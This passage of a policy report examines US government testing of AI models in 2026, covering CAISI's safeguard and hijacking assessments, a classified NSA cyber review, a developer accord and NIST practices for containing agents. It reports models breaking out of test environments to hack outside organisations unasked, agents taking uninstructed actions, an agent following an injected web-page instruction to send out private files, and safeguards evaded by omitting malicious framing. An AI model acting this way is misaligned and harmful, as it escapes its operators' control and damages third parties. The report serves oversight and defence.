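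The framing of the results is harder to defend than the measurements. Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested three models from one company. The section on political narratives may matter to a customer who wants accurate answers, but it has little to do with whether an attacker can take over an agent. Including it alongside the security tests made it easier to read those tests as a judgment about a country.

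CAISI's scores also differed from those developers had reported for their own models, especially in software engineering. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the researchers attributed the gaps to chance and to differences in agent set-up, computing budgets, tools and data.

### Putting a number on a model's lag

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI's next overall comparison with the US frontier was in May 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind.

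To get there, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who have sat exams of different difficulty. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then scales them so that every 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore has a predicted success rate of about 93%.

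| Benchmark | Test items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench, rewriting a program in another language | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly, which is an advantage over a developer's report. The large gap on PortBench doesn't show that V4 Pro had seen the public tests during training, because the gap is just as large on the hacking challenges, which are public. V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long, difficult tasks than at answering questions.

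In the same evaluation, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. That reverses the 2025 finding on cost and fits poorly with the message that American AI dominates. CAISI published the result anyway, which is some evidence that politics affected the choice of subject and the press release more than the measurements.

A single ability score also hides how a model's performance varies between kinds of task. The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, which doesn't fit CAISI's later cyber results very well. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% at turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, but on hacking challenges it scored 66% to GPT-5.5's 71%. Someone worried about one kind of attack needs the separate results.

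### Safeguards that depend on the wording

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest example of why one safeguard test isn't enough. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the model's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It performed about as well overall as a US model released six months earlier, and about as well on cyber tasks as one released four months earlier.

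CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, without describing any malicious purpose, and the model never refused. A developer that reported only the first test could truthfully say that its model refused most requests for help with cyberattacks, but the report would omit the second result.

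GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI planted 31 public attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and the Chinese model resisted all of them, less than a year after Lutnick's warning about foreign AI. CAISI then used an automated system that tries one attack after another to find those that work on the particular model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US ones. This second test is closer to what a determined attacker does, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

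None of this makes GLM-5.2 safe if someone downloads it and removes its refusals. CAISI tested the model only with prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Six days after the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary cyber assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, split into steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so these averages understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the US models. The agencies still thought Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards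 didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

### What a score depends on

Each of these results applies to one version of a model and one level of elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do. The GLM-5.2 report is unusually explicit about this. The model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also limited each attempt at the hacking challenges and PortBench to a million "weighted tokens", a measure of the text that a model reads and writes, and gave the model at most 300 messages to build each attack on V8. A government or criminal group with more money could let the model work for longer, and the report doesn't show how much further it would get.

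Safeguards also affect capability scores, because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it. CAISI therefore tested the US models' capabilities with their outer filters off, and their safeguards with the filters on. This was the right choice, because capability tests should measure what a model could do, while safeguard tests should measure what the public can get it to do. But CAISI left each model's trained refusals in place in both tests. An attacker can remove those refusals from a downloadable model, so its capability score could still be too low.

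In the comparison of safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any. The Chinese setup matches what a customer gets by downloading the weights and adding no filters, but it doesn't show how the Chinese companies' own online services behave. CAISI warns that tests of those services might give different results.

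The results also go out of date quickly. CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks later, on 14 August. NIST has since posted an item about the newer model.

CAISI can report that a model answered 8% or 94% of malicious requests, which is much better evidence than a developer's statement that it tested its safeguards. However good the tests are, someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable, and CAISI hasn't. A poor result also has no automatic consequence for the developer. The tests are most useful to customers choosing between models, who only need to know which one is more secure.

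### Guidance on how to measure

NIST has been publishing a series of voluntary documents, numbered AI 800, that add the detail on measurement the AI RMF lacks.

AI 800-1 concerns the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Under the drafts, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the weights from theft, and confirm that they have managed the risk before deploying the model. AI 800-1 is much closer to a frontier developer's concerns than the Core is, but the developer still decides how much risk is too much.

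AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. Evaluators should first define what they want to find out, then choose a benchmark that measures it. ExecutiveGov adds that they should report the uncertainty in a score and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Lutnick's summary of the DeepSeek results, that "American AI dominates", would not have met this standard.

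The advice on choosing a benchmark concerns what researchers call construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. NIST's example is a claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark shows only that it answers mathematics problems accurately. The gap between test performance and the ability being claimed can be wider for a dangerous capability. For example, a model may correctly answer every exam question about a toxic chemical and still be of little use to someone trying to make it.

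NIST's *New Report* introduced AI 800-3, on analysing benchmark results with statistical models such as item response theory. A further report, from March 2026, covers the post-deployment monitoring of AI systems that Measure 2.4 calls for.

Outside companies have started to build some of the tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It should help government agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

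### Measuring what a model adds to a person's ability

Benchmarks test a model working alone or with software tools. NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers decide at random who gets the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't.

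These trials can go wrong in many ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) organises its guidelines around four kinds of validity that social scientists have long used, and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability. The examples below come from a hypothetical trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

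| Kind of validity | What it asks | How the trial could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the difference bigger than chance would produce? | Each group has only 20 people |
| Internal | Did the model cause the difference? | People in the group without the model use a chatbot on their phones |
| Construct | Does the task measure the ability that matters? | Participants write plans that please the graders but would fail in a laboratory |
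| External | Would the result hold elsewhere? | The volunteers are students, and the people of concern have years of training |

A small trial can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 20% of people can complete a dangerous task without the model and 40% can with it. That doubling would be alarming, but a trial with 20 people in each group would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 80 people in each group. If a developer ran the smaller trial and reported "no significant uplift", the most likely explanation would be that the trial was too small.

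In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run into further difficulties and recorded some emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned test infrastructure. Versioning helps when a model or its tools change during a trial, because otherwise the first and last participants may have used different systems.

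It is also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. METR had found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and it began a larger study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR came to distrust the new data. More programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helped those programmers most, the study would underestimate how useful it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up.

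Comparing two models avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Researchers randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison measures how much a new model adds to an old one, but not how much either adds to a person working alone, which is often what a government wants to know about a weapons risk.

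### A test with data nobody has seen

A part of NIST other than CAISI runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026. Under NIST's plan (2026), outside organisations can contribute data they have never released and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment. NIST will publish a leaderboard with each model's score and the uncertainty in that score.

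This is a good design for honest measurement, but so far it has little bearing on frontier risk. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks, which involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST started with results from a single model and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. The plan is to measure how well models perform, although Kelley described the programme as focused on safety. None of the first tasks tests whether a model would help an attacker or evade human control.

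Participation is also voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so a leaderboard of volunteers may make the industry look better than it is.

### Testing before release, and who sees the results

CAISI can test a downloadable model at any time, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials from across the government would be able to take part, in classified settings where necessary, and that NIST expected the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

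It was unclear what CAISI would test for, and Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said the centre needed to publish this as well as the names of its partners. "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them," Lynch wrote. For example, testing whether a model can find software flaws does little to show whether it would help an amateur attack a hospital. NIST later took down its announcement of the agreements and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation.

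On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and later accounts mostly repeat its story. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

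Senator Ted Budd responded to the report by writing to two senior White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

Some secrecy is as reasonable here as in METR's reviews. But a score, a description of the attacker and the testing budget would usually reveal much less than the attack itself. CAISI published all three for GLM-5.2.

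If there was a pause, it was short or partial. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. Both cover Chinese models that anyone can download and include American models only for comparison. A customer can therefore learn from CAISI how GLM-5.2 responds to 30 malicious requests, but CAISI's findings on an unreleased model from Google, Microsoft or xAI may reach only the company and the government.

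## The federal review of frontier models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government another way to examine unreleased models. Like CAISI's agreements with developers, it relies on companies to volunteer, but it gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Unlike the AI RMF, it also calls for the government to set a threshold, which is classified.

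### How the review works

Under Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to set up a review with five parts:

1. *Benchmark.* The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. *Threshold.* They settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
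3. *Designation.* A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. *Access.* If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days.
5. *Trusted partners.* The developer and the government choose organisations that will get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

NIST has only a minor part in the review. The three lead agencies have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, along with several White House officials.

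The order is unclear about who makes the most important decision. Right after the passage on the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA's director and others. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release that news reports often give as the end point. A developer that gave its partners a month with a model before the public launch would therefore have to submit it about two months before the launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

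Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a standard clause at the end, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model couldn't rely on the order in court.

### One capability instead of every risk

Unlike the AI RMF, which gives an organisation a process for managing any risk it identifies, the order gives the government a test for a single capability.

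| | AI RMF | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Any that the organisation identifies | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold | The organisation's own risk tolerance | A classified level that the government sets |
| Evidence | Tests and records that the organisation chooses | The government's classified benchmark |
| Who checks | Internal experts, independent assessors or both | The NSA, with other agencies |
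| What follows | The organisation decides whether to go ahead | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees |

This fixes one weakness of the AI RMF, because a developer can't choose a risk tolerance that suits its own model. But the review's scope is much narrower than the framework's. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would never qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security.

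The threshold also serves a different purpose from the one in the rewritten Measure 2.7. A system fails that test if attacks on it succeed too often, whereas crossing the NSA's threshold only makes a model eligible for review. Unlike SaferAI's criteria, the order contains no second threshold for how good the model's safeguards must be before release. Two equally capable models would get the same designation even if one refused every malicious request and the other refused none.

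### What became known about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by its deadline. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so observers expected to see its details. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

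The White House went through the framework with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on these meetings. They gave these details to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

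- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
- A model under review stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
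- Officials from across the administration take part in the review, instead of a single office.
- The White House encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their final form.

Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because an early version may be much less capable than the one the public gets. But testing this late leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem before launch.

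OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They reportedly persuaded the White House not to interfere with A/B testing during development, in which a company compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes this to Politico. If those tests involve the public, some people could use a version of a model before the government has examined it.

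Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because a check before release is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterward. Some open models are also effective at carrying out attacks, as CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3 showed. Two practical reasons support the exclusion: a Chinese developer is unlikely to give a model to the NSA, and CAISI can test open models after release. Neither reason applies to an American company that is about to publish its weights.

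The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted it published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models had mostly missed the preview that large companies received.

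### Pressure on developers to take part

In June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apparently acted because another company had reported a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The models were unavailable for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). OpenAI then limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before the model's general release on 9 July, while working with the government.

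Developers therefore have good reasons to cooperate with a legally voluntary review. Campus Technology notes that the federal government also controls contracts, research funding and access to classified work. This is more pressure than NIST has ever put on a company to follow the AI RMF.

But the pressure isn't tied to any stated criterion. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, when it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center says the June restriction raised questions about whether this dispute had played a part. The administration's allies denied that it had. Because there was no published standard to compare the decision with, outsiders could only guess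 at the motive.

It is also unclear what happens if the government still has concerns when the 30 days run out. Under the order, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. De Mooy proposes making release the default, requiring a named legal power and written reasons for any further restriction, and letting developers appeal to a different authority.

### Secrecy and undetected errors

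The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed test of hacking ability would also help hackers. A hostile government could use it to measure its own models and see what to improve. Developers could also train on published tasks.

This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but the test can go wrong in ways that only someone who sees the method would notice. Suppose the threshold were a score of 60 on 100 hacking challenges, and a model could solve 65% of them. If the model refused one in ten of the challenges it could solve, its expected score would be 58.5, and it would probably escape review. Even if it never refused, it would score below 60 by chance about one time in eight. A small computing budget could lower the score further. CAISI published enough about its test of GLM-5.2 for readers to spot limits of this kind, but they can't do so for the NSA's benchmark.

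Secrecy also makes the result less useful to everyone else, because customers won't know which tests a model went through or how it compared with other models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the public "can’t scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", as quoted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The libertarian Cato Institute objected that a hidden testing regime can't build public trust.

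De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government has published the technical limits that bring a product under these controls, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. She also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Publishing this information would not give an attacker much help.

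Her comparison isn't perfect, because anyone can measure a key's length, whereas a model's score for hacking ability depends on how hard the testers try. The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to measure, and the EU and some US proposals use it as a threshold. De Mooy considers it suitable only for deciding which models to look at. A developer can stay just below the threshold, or make a model more dangerous with further training that uses little extra computing.

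### A proposal for independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) accepts that the benchmark will stay classified but argues that someone else should check it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. On that reading, nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake.

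Under the proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services.

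An extra assessor would take time and cost money. The federation thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because if the centres needed ten of the 30 days, the agencies would have a third less time for their own work, unless both worked in parallel.

The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. A centre that told the NSA its benchmark was flawed would be criticising part of its main customer. Even so, a second technical team could find the kind of error in the 60-point example, so the proposal is clearly better than no check.

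The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. About 100 organisations had early access in August, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A bank that can use a new model early to find its own security flaws has a head start on attackers and on other banks. The federation wants the criteria to be based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be whether it runs a service that the public depends on and can quickly repair the flaws it finds. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the benchmark.

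### The accord with six developers

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a separate voluntary accord. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

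*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The accord's text allows for the steps to become law later.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters report on the schedule, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

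| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor whether models stay aligned in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

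The auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so they could differ between companies. All four items are process criteria, which a company can meet by hiring someone, announcing something or holding a meeting. The accord has no penalties for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditors will depend on the companies' goodwill, much as METR does. The accord may change very little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators working inside the company.

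The accord addresses a risk that the June order leaves out. Its controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed similar incidents of its own. The NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system, while the accord's controls concern whether it does so without being asked. A company that takes the controls seriously could therefore learn something the benchmark wouldn't reveal.

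### CISA's absence from the task force

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, and that experts expect this to cause trouble when the group has to work with critical infrastructure operators.

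The June order makes CISA one of the three agencies behind the benchmark and the voluntary framework. It also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But by June the agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. It already had a secondary role in the government's response to AI hacking in May, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

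The loss goes beyond one agency's influence because CISA was supposed to protect customers, such as small hospitals, when a review found a model very good at attacking networks. An intelligence agency is well placed to make that judgment, but the finding still has to lead to protection.

### Calls for a mandatory review

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework with a sound technical basis. They wanted to know how the government would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

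Other proposals would make testing compulsory. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Hawley called for its passage in response to the June order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The campaign group ARI wants mandatory, enforceable standards and argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers can't be left to write them alone.

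A legal duty to submit models for testing would close the most obvious gap in the order, which is that a developer can decline to submit a dangerous model. It would also make a secret threshold much harder to defend than it is under voluntary testing, because developers can't reliably obey a law without knowing which models it covers.

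## Cybersecurity controls extended to AI training and testing

The federal review takes place shortly before a model's release, but an AI agent can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published security practices for training and testing. The agencies based these practices on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes that is separate from the AI RMF. NIST also has a draft profile that adapts the CSF for every organisation that uses AI.

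### The six functions of CSF 2.0

The AI RMF refers organisations to the CSF for the cybersecurity part of AI risk, and the two frameworks have the same structure. CSF 2.0 has six functions, 22 categories and 106 subcategories, or outcomes. The examples in the table come from Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, which summarised NIST's draft profile.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Example of advice on AI |
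|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk | 6 | Add AI-specific risks to statements of risk tolerance |
| Identify | Understanding the organisation's risks | 3 | Decide when to switch off an AI tool's autonomy |
| Protect | Safeguards against those risks | 5 | Give each AI system its own identity and credentials |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | 2 | Work out what new monitoring the actions of AI systems need |
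| Respond | Acting on an incident | 4 | Set criteria for sorting AI-related incidents |
| Recover | Restoring systems and operations | 2 | Review how AI defence tools performed |

The CSF doesn't specify how an organisation should reach an outcome. A company that already uses it will have arranged its staff, controls and records under these headings, which is the main reason to fit AI into them.

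### The draft Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework's 106 outcomes to three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, including their data and supply chains. Defend covers using AI in an organisation's cyber-defence, and Thwart covers preparing for attackers who use AI. A hospital might protect its diagnostic model from tampering under Secure, use AI to sort security alerts under Defend, and train staff to recognise a deepfaked voice under Thwart.

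Each outcome has a proposed priority in each area. Priority 1 (high) outcomes are to be addressed as soon as resources allow, and priority 2 (moderate) outcomes next. Priority 3 ("foundational") outcomes are less urgent but still necessary. Where AI changes nothing, the entry refers readers to standard cybersecurity practices.

Megas and colleagues based the priorities on expert opinion and observations in the field, and they call the process "a subjective exercise". They do not estimate how much any outcome would reduce the number of attacks, so a priority of 1 can guide what to do first but is a poor basis for grading anyone. The draft should also explain every high or moderate priority, but under Thwart it gives the outcome on stakeholders' expectations a priority of 2 with only the standard-practices entry.

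The profile is for AI developers as well as users, though its examples for the Secure area are mostly of users, such as restaurants forecasting demand and power grids balancing loads. Under Thwart, Megas and colleagues discuss agents that can carry out several stages of a cyberattack, but assume that an adversary is directing the agents. None of the profile's three areas centres on an agent that breaks into a system without being asked to.

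### Following one outcome through the profile

GV.RM-02, an outcome in the risk management category of Govern, calls for an organisation to establish, communicate and maintain statements of how much risk it will accept. Megas and colleagues advise everyone to reconsider their tolerance for AI risk often, because both threats and defences are changing.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile gives GV.RM-02, which covers risk appetite and risk tolerance statements, a moderate priority under Secure and Defend. For both, it advises organizations to add AI-specific risks to these statements and update them regularly. Under Thwart, GV.RM-02 gets a high priority, the only one among the first eight outcomes in Govern. Yet the advice there is vaguer, stating only that new recommendations on risk tolerance "may be needed" as AI-enabled attacks emerge.

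A frontier developer could follow all of this guidance by adding "we have a low tolerance for incidents involving AI agents" to a policy and reviewing the policy every six months. A more useful policy would specify when the company acts, such as stopping a test if an agent contacts any outside system it wasn't given. The profile doesn't call for that much detail, so the company sets its own limit, as it does under Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF.

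The priorities may still change. NIST said participants at a January 2026 workshop questioned how stable the profile would be over time and asked for consistent terms and more specific guidance. In April, NIST (2026) reopened discussion of the approach to priorities and their wording in the first of three online sessions. ExecutiveGov had reported that NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page, still listed the project's status as reviewing comments.

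### Ten practices for training and evaluation

NIST, NSA and CISA released their voluntary joint practices on 16 October 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said that their models left test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for such environments.

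| Stage | Key practices | Closest CSF functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure monitors to improve operational integrity | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Respond |
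| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming SI agent activity | Recover |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Parts of Respond and Recover |

The CSF treats communication as part of responding and recovering. The agencies made it a separate stage, with three of the ten practices, probably because the people harmed in these incidents may have no connection to the developer.

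The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they matter especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Evaluators often turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do, as CAISI did with the outer filters on American models. The version being tested can therefore be more dangerous than the one customers get.

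The technical controls in practice 1 are mostly familiar: limits on access, isolation, network restrictions and a means of stopping an agent quickly. Unusually, the agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" security mistakes, so a developer has to treat its own product as a capable intruder. CISA's earlier guidance on AI was mostly about outside intruders.

### Why the agencies defined a new kind of incident

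Under the existing federal definition, a cybersecurity incident threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or violates the law or a security policy. When a developer's agent hacks another company during a test, the developer's AI system is the source of the threat rather than its target, and the developer's own computers may be working normally.

The agencies therefore defined an "SI control incident", where "SI" is the federal government's new term for AI. An incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules or controls its operator has set. The rules can be implicit, and nobody outside the company has to be harmed. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

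The two kinds of incident overlap, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| During a test, an agent breaks into another company's server unasked | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with valid access to a payment system makes a payment nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent obeys an attacker's instruction hidden in a web page and sends out private files | No | Yes |
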